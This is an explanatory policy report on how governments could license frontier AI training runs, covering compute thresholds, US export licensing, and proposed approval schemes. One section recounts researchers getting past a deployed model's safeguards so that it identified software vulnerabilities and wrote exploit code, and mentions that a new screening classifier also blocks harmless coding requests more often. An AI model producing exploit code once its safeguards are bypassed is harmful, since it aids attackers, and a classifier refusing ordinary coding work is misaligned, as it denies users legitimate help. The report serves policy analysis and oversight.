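# Technical review and approval structures for licensing frontier AI training runs

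## What is a training licence, and why is compute used to decide who needs one?

A training licence is official permission that a developer legally needs to start or continue a very large computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Governments have long required similar permission to build a nuclear reactor or sell a new medicine. No mandatory licence for AI training appears to be in force anywhere as of October 2026, so most of the evidence on how a licensing body should work comes from proposals and from those older fields.

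The computation in question is a training run, which adjusts an AI model's parameters, or weights, step by step until its outputs improve. These parameters are the very large set of numbers that make up the model. When a developer first starts up a model on a cluster of chips, the numbers are random and the model has no useful abilities, as the policy analyst Gregory Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model acquires general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. Shorter stages follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both pretraining and later reinforcement learning count as training runs. During a run, developers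 save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine before the run ends.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

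### What a licence could cover

A legislature could attach the licence to the developer, the computing cluster, a single training run or the finished model. A developer licence depends on characteristics of the organisation, such as its security practices. A cluster licence covers a site full of chips, whose owner might not train any models there itself. A run licence covers one planned computation, and a model licence governs the finished model's release.

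Smith shows how several of these could fit together, using Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in early 2024. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which large-scale training takes place. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model in one of them and a third to release the result. Under a simpler scheme, the developer would get one licence before development begins and keep it by meeting requirements through training and release. Smith also considers a licence for release alone, with rules that also cover how the developer trained the model. Relying on a release licence alone could leave it too late to prevent harm, because thieves could steal a powerful model from a poorly secured cluster during training, months before anyone applies to release it.

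A licence for the training run closes that gap but makes the reviewers' job harder, because the model does not yet exist when the developer applies. They need a fact about the model that they can know before training starts.

### Why compute is the first filter

Training compute is such a fact. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to calculate it. The first counts hardware:

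C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. The second works from the design of the model and suits many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The guidelines assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and runs at 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, ten thousand H100s would reach the larger numbers in current laws, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, in a little over 23 days and about 234 days respectively.

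Developers must reserve chips on this scale well ahead, so they can estimate a run's compute before it starts, as the Commission expects. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, points out that a cloud provider could also verify usage without seeing the developer's proprietary information. It adds that compute rises with cost, which keeps the burden on the richest developers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions another advantage, that few companies make the chips.

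Training compute can help decide who needs a licence because it is related to what a model can do. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises along with data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about, such as whether a car crashes. On either view, compute predicts a model's general capability better than it predicts which dangerous things the model will be able to do. It is therefore good enough for choosing which runs to examine, but not for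 judging whether any one of them is safe.

The number of runs a threshold covers depends on how high it is set. Erben and colleagues recommend targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The lowest threshold in European practice, 10^23 FLOP, covers far more. When the Commission published its guidelines, The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above it. A licensing body could hardly examine each application by hand at that threshold.

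### What the current thresholds trigger

Crossing a compute threshold can have four different legal consequences. Notification means telling an authority about a model or a run. Registration puts the developer on an official list. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows the rules or its own published policies. Prior approval, the only one of the four that is a licence, requires the developer to wait for permission.

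The EU AI Act requires notification rather than a licence. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The article does not require the provider to get permission, and training can continue while the Commission reads the notification. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides how to classify it. This classification determines the provider's duties but does not restrict its freedom to train.

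New York requires the largest companies to register. The law firm DWT describes the state's amended RAISE Act in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in the state. The statement covers business names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which would let an official judge whether a training run is safe. DWT describes no point at which the state approves or refuses a run.

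California's SB 53, which the AI-law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same 10^26 threshold and relies on publication and incident reports. Its history shows that legislators treat audits as a separate choice. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill once required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped that requirement to address opposition.

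| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Prior approval? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No | In application since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | In application since August 2025 |
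| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report at release, incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | No | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Similar to California's, plus the disclosure statement for large developers | No | Effective January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | No | Revoked |

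In 2023, President Biden issued the order in the last row of the table. President Trump revoked it when he took office, and a different executive order on AI followed in June 2026. Legislators have drafted bills that would require permission, but none of the laws in the table does.

Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set numerical thresholds. It distinguishes the threshold above which a run would need a licence or monitoring from a higher one above which the agreement would prohibit it. These thresholds vary widely. Scher's proposal would regulate runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them from 10^24, while Miotti's and Aguirre's would both regulate from 10^25 and ban from 10^27. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs from 10^25, the figure at which the EU asks for a notification. Some proposals also limit a cluster's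 speed. Under Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, a cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would constrain a run before the ban did.

A licensing rule would also need more precision than a notification rule. The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure, and tells providers who expect to stay below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use. Suppose a developer forecasts 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the run ends 30% higher, at 1.17 × 10^26. Under a notification rule, the developer could comply by notifying the regulator promptly, but if 10^26 FLOP were the threshold for a licence, it would have carried out part of the run unlawfully. A licensing law would have to set a buffer below its threshold or require developers to apply as soon as their forecast changes.

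### Where the measure fails

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that these gains are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26, and the training run would fall below both the EU and American thresholds. Meanwhile, the largest runs grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

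The Commission must adjust its threshold when technological change requires it, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year. Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on what the licence is for. Erben and colleagues would have it follow the frontier, rising as training runs grow, which makes sense if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen before. A regulator more worried about a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would have to lower the threshold as that ability took less compute to produce, and would soon face many more applicants.

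Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. The EU and California both count its compute towards the total, but a modest addition can change a model a great deal. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training which teaches a model to reason at length can be extremely efficient, and that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites because it needs fewer exchanges of updates between machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A licensing body that adopted this rule would miss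 most modifications. Scher's proposal tries to address this by banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP, whatever the size of the original run.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this training data, unless the data are publicly accessible, but not the far greater amount used to train the larger model. By contrast, New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models once their own compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act's definition, as DWT reports it, is based only on training compute.

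The remaining gap is compute used after training. A model can produce better answers if it works longer on each one, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU, US federal and British thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to this later use of compute. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes heavily when used. He offers no measurements to support those figures, but the mechanism is real, and no refinement of the training threshold would account for it.

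These are strong reasons not to let compute settle whether a run may proceed, but weaker reasons not to use it as a first filter. Ansari, who criticises thresholds, still calls them a useful pre-screen. Because a threshold can miss risky models and catch safe ones, regulators need a way to correct both kinds of mistake. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and can exempt a model above it if the provider proves that the presumption of systemic risk is wrong. Existing or planned safeguards do not count as proof, because they concern how well the provider manages the risk rather than whether it exists.

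### Review, advice and decision

Judging a run that the filter has picked out involves three jobs. In technical review, experts examine the application and produce findings or a recommendation. In the advisory job, a committee, often of outsiders, weighs those findings and tells the licensing body what it should do. The decision is the legal act of granting, refusing or withdrawing the licence, and it may fall to one official, a small committee or the body's full membership (the plenary). A single office can do all three jobs, or the law can divide them. The AI Act already separates advice from decision in designating models. A scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, but only the Commission can designate it.

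Writers on licensing also use the term "conditional approval", which can mean either that approval depends on passing tests the licensing body has published beforehand (defined criteria) or that the body has granted a licence with duties attached (licence conditions). Smith proposes both. A developer would have to demonstrate that a model behaves safely before getting a licence to release it, which is a criterion, and would have to keep monitoring the model after release, which is a condition. An applicant who fails a criterion never starts, but a developer who breaches a condition already has a run or product under way, so the licensing body must be able to suspend it. For training runs, much of the useful evidence can only be gathered under licence conditions, because the checkpoints that testers would examine do not exist when the developer applies.

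## How do governments already approve AI chips and models?

The United States already has a licensing system that affects frontier AI, but it covers exports rather than training. A company needs a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and applications go through a procedure with deadlines, votes and appeals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two finished AI models through a single letter from the Commerce Secretary, and their developer responded by taking them offline worldwide.

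### How a chip export application moves through the government

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues export licences for civilian goods that also have military uses. President Clinton set the procedure in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The regulations in BIS's *Part 750* still had the same steps and deadlines in March 2026.

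When a company applies to ship AI chips to a data centre abroad, a 90-day review period begins once BIS enters the completed application in its system. BIS has nine days to check that the company has classified the chips correctly, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS staff consider the chips, their intended use, the reliability of everyone involved in the deal and any relevant intelligence. Among the other departments, Energy looks mainly for risks of nuclear proliferation, while Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability.

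Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose members are officials from the same departments and Commerce. The Commerce Secretary appoints a chair, who considers the departments' recommendations and anything the applicant presents in person, and then decides alone, without a committee vote. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones.

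| Stage | Who decides | How | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | Staff decide or refer the case | 9 days | 9 |
| Department review | State, Defense, Energy | Recommendations only | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | Alone | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
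| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | President | Alone | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The time limits add up to 90 days, the maximum for settling an application or referring it to the President. An application can still take much longer, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, and while officials check the recipient's identity and reliability. The chair's 14 days may not be a strict limit either, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as an average.

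This arrangement saves senior officials' time, because cabinet secretaries vote on a shipment only if the head of a department objects in writing. It also keeps some expertise separate from the decision, since representatives of the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency sit on all three bodies without a vote.

The applicant has fewer rights than the departments and cannot use the series of appeals available to them. If BIS intends to deny a licence, it must tell the applicant the legal basis, the specific considerations (as far as national security allows) and any changes that might make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial through a separate procedure. Clinton's order creates no right to challenge the process in court. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice.

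### A committee that can restrict more easily than it can relax

Another committee, the End-User Review Committee, decides which foreign organisations deserve more or less trust in general. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. It controls the Entity List, which names organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. It also approves "validated end-users", foreign customers who may receive certain items without a separate licence for each shipment.

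When the committee votes on the Entity List or on validated end-users, one department can stop it from relaxing a control but not from tightening one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulations as they stood in August 2026, lets a majority add an organisation to the Entity List but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant validated end-user status but only a majority to withdraw it.

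That veto lets a lone objector force a matter up to more senior officials, but not settle it. The committee must normally vote within 30 days, and any department that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority. A licensing body for training runs could use the same combination, requiring a unanimous vote to approve a run and a majority to suspend one, with an appeal to prevent deadlock.

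The voting rules for adding organisations to the Entity List do not determine how often officials use them. By July 2026, BIS had not added an organisation since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global (2026).

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their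 report.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

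BIS uses what export lawyers call "is informed" letters to tell companies privately that they need a licence for particular transactions. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had already used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China.

The interagency committees were not involved in the decision. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The regulations allow the End-User Review Committee to decide to send an "is informed" letter, but Lutnick signed this one himself. The other departments would normally have taken part only if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

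#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

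It is doubtful whether either provision covers access to a model over the internet. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

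An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, considers one answer the department might give, which is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology because a rival could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unpersuasive because, under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States an ordinary program's compiled code does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

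The letter's scope is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

#### What the government disclosed about its reasons

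Lutnick gave no specific reasons in the letter, and the public saw the text only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards. Kessler later told the House committee that the decision came from a risk evaluation, not a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

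Most of the public technical evidence therefore comes from Anthropic. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives supported the company in an open letter that called the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

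#### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use the next day.

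In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear how much the new classifier changed the government's view of the risk.

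Anthropic's promises resemble licence conditions, because the department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks them. It can also do so "should circumstances change". As Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. A chip exporter facing denial of its application has more protection, since BIS must at least give the legal basis and identify any changes that would lead it to reconsider.

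### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a much less strict arrangement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

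The order also gave the departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but industry representatives argued this would slow releases.

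Unlike the compute thresholds in California and New York, the federal test measures what a model can do. Capability is a more direct measure of danger, but the threshold is secret, and the test can't be run until the developer has a model to test. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, it could also miss a model whose main danger is biological.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Lutnick's letter did not strictly contradict this, because it relied on export law rather than the order, but in practice it made the voluntary framework look much less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6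 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the result as a "licensing system in disguise". Its main complaint is that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes an AI agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but argues that a formal agency would have to base its decisions on technical grounds and specific risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. On that view, the informal system is in some ways worse than the formal licensing that the order disclaims.

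Anthropic's experience supports this criticism. The company had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the controls still came three days after release. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

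Kessler testified that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, and he pointed to the executive order as the framework for now. He also rejected the idea that more regulation "equates to more national security". Developers could not tell from this what result they would have to achieve. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS had worked out which technical features of a model concerned it, it could publish a control in a temporary category already in the export rules. Every developer would then know the threshold.

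### Do any of these rules reach training?

China's main approval step also comes at release. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, providers of services to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures restrict the data providers may use for training, but they do not require permission before a training run. They also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. This standing procedure covers a whole class of services, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to two models from a single company.

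American export licences for chips come closer to controlling training, since nobody can carry out a large run without the hardware. BIS can refuse to license a sale to a foreign developer or attach conditions to it. It reviews the buyer and the intended use, but no one examines the design of a particular run. An American developer that buys its chips at home needs no export licence. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer consult the government before a model is finished, but section 3(c) rules out using the order to require a licence for development.

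Lutnick's letter could have affected training indirectly, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, a broad reading of the same reasoning could require a company to get a licence before foreign staff develop or maintain its AI infrastructure. The government could then disrupt a training run by excluding some of the people working on it, without anyone assessing whether the run was dangerous.

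## What approval steps have been proposed for large training runs?

Existing American controls apply when a company exports chips or gives people access to a finished model. Several authors and legislators have proposed requiring developers to get permission earlier, before or during a large training run. No legislature had enacted any of these proposals by November 2026.

### Five gates in *Certified Safe*

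The most detailed proposal is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US procedure for approving new aircraft designs. Salvador proposes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy and divides its work into five phases: ideation, before training, training, compliance and post-deployment. Each phase ends in a gate, where the agency must approve a document or an action before the project can continue.

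During ideation, the developer talks informally with officials about the planned model and how to show that it is safe. The phase ends when the developer reports how much compute it intends to use. Normally only runs above 10^26 FLOP continue to the next phase, but officials could include a smaller run if the model's design is unusual, such as a new architecture. A developer could lie about its plans, but Salvador thinks this problem is manageable because spending on such a scale is hard to hide.

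The agency then sets up a certification Board for the project, made up of independent machine-learning experts, the senior officials assigned to the project and any consultants the Board asks for. The Board decides how closely to be involved based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to release the model. It can accept or reject the developer's materials at every gate, including the last, so the outside experts take part in both the technical review and the decision. Salvador gives no fixed size or voting rule for the Board, so it is unclear whether the officials could outvote the outsiders.

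#### The application to train

The developer's main document at this stage is the Training Authorization Application, which has five parts:

- details of the model, including its architecture, its training data and where the developer plans to deploy it
- a timeline showing how much compute each stage of training will use
- forecasts of how well the model will perform at various checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each
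- safety measures, which must be working when training starts and must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
- evidence that the data centres, and anywhere else the developer will store the model, are secure enough against theft

The other parts depend heavily on the forecasts, because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards and a more secure site. Salvador expects this to encourage honest forecasts, since a developer that overestimates its model's capabilities pays for protection it does not need, and the Board may pause the run if the developer underestimates them.

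The forecasts are also the weakest part of the application. Researchers can convert scaling-law predictions into expected test scores, but Salvador concedes that these methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. Salvador would accept wide tolerance ranges for especially novel models. A surprising result is less likely to fall outside a wider range, so the check is least sensitive for the designs that officials understand least.

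If the Board can verify the forecasts, safety measures and security, the agency issues a Training Authorization. The authorization fixes the model's design, the timetable, the compute for each stage and the data centres the developer may use.

#### Decisions made while the model trains

During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If a result falls outside the tolerance range, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to strengthen its security. The Board can pause the run in extreme cases. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best existing ones after a third of its training and that the developer expects to improve much further. The Board can also pause a run if it would probably not have approved the run based on the new forecast.

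Meanwhile, officials and the developer agree on what the model must do to qualify for release. The agency takes the lead on a list of requirements, called the Certification Basis, and the developer on a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one. Aviation and medicines regulators treat this planning as a separate phase, but Salvador fits it into the training phase, which usually lasts several months anyway.

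Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and reliably testable, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of bias. Salvador also wants the whole list to cover every serious danger. These aims conflict because a list of precise tests can look thorough while missing a danger that nobody thought to test for. Salvador suggests that the first lists rely more on broad principles, until regulators have more experience.

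A developer would therefore pay for a training run before knowing exactly what it must show to release the model. Salvador proposes reducing this uncertainty by putting general requirements in federal regulations, with special conditions for unusual designs, but does not draft the requirements.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card stating how the developer may use the model and which safeguards the developer must keep.

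Salvador would accept a first version of the system that requires approval only before release, and would add approval for training once models become more attractive to thieves. That order makes sense if theft is the main reason to control training. It fits less well with the Board's power to pause a run, which is based on the idea that a rapidly improving model can be dangerous before anyone releases or steals it.

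### From notification to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes similar requirements, introduced in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the model's expected capabilities, its risks, information security and testing plans. Independent assessors could give the company feedback, or outside auditors could carry out the assessment themselves.

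In the last stage, regulators would have to approve each run, as they do for some hazardous biological experiments and rocket launches. They should refuse any run if they cannot confirm that its risks are low enough, so uncertainty would count against the developer.

Belfield argues that a risk assessment would add little to a developer's work because frontier runs are expensive and slow, and companies already assess their risks during planning. Only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument supports requiring an assessment more strongly than it supports requiring approval. A company loses little by sharing a document it has largely written already, but it could lose a great deal if its chips sit idle while it waits for approval.

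Rules on security would tighten over the same period. At first, companies would only tell the government how they protect their models, but the government could later set binding standards. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield reports that no company had reached that level in 2024, so a government that required it for approval that year would have had to refuse every application.

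To catch developers who never apply, Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The government could halt unreported runs and punish the developer or the data centre, depending on how much each was to blame.

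After independent tests, regulators could also block a model's release and ask for more testing, better safeguards or further training.

The main incentive to take part is access to chips. A government could prevent a company from accumulating enough advanced chips for a frontier run unless it accepted oversight. Belfield acknowledges that this depends on frontier training continuing to need huge concentrations of hardware. Better algorithms, or advances in training a model across many sites, would weaken the approach.

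Belfield does not define when a government should move from one stage to the next. The shift to approval would come "in time", as models become more capable and the risks grow. A government that waits for clear evidence of greater risk might still only require notification when it needs the power to refuse a training run.

### Three kinds of licence

The campaign group ControlAI would skip the early stages. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning existing government AI safety institutes into independent regulators that could issue three kinds of licence.

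Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, they would submit risk-reduction plans that match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risks.

Data centres and cloud providers operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed at their peak, based on the European Commission's figure for the chip. A cluster of that size would take more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP even at full speed, which means many licensed operators could not complete a covered run on their own. The low threshold makes it harder to split a run between unlicensed clusters, because a developer would need at least twelve of them, all running at the limit,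 to finish in 100 days.

Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer building on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic if the new application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. ControlAI does not explain who would judge whether an increase is significant, and the amount of compute used would be a poor measure of the increase.

ControlAI would also prohibit some AI systems even below the compute thresholds, including those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, those without a safety case and those that improve or develop other AI systems. A developer that broke a prohibition could lose its licences and face criminal prosecution, and the regulator could delete its models.

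Under ControlAI's proposal, an AI Safety Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. ControlAI does not specify who would decide individual applications.

### Bills before the US Congress

#### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights, according to a summary on the legislative website Congress Docket.

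The bill prohibits developers from deploying a system unless they have met those duties. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for withholding information or deploying a system unlawfully.

This is weaker than a licence, because deployment depends on whether the developer has cooperated. A company that took part in the tests and supplied everything the department requested could release a model that performed badly. The bill also does not require permission to train. However, the fine also applies to withholding information, so the department might be able to demand a model's weights before release.

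The minimum fine comes to $365 million for a year of violations. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over $100 million, and Belfield expected frontier runs to soon cost billions. A very large developer might therefore treat that fine as a cost of doing business.

The bill could still lead to a stricter system. It requires the department to plan a further framework that includes proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Congress would then have test results to consider before deciding whether to require approval. The Senate had not debated the bill on the floor by June 2026.

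#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill (H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had established safety rules and procedures for reviewing models. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice.

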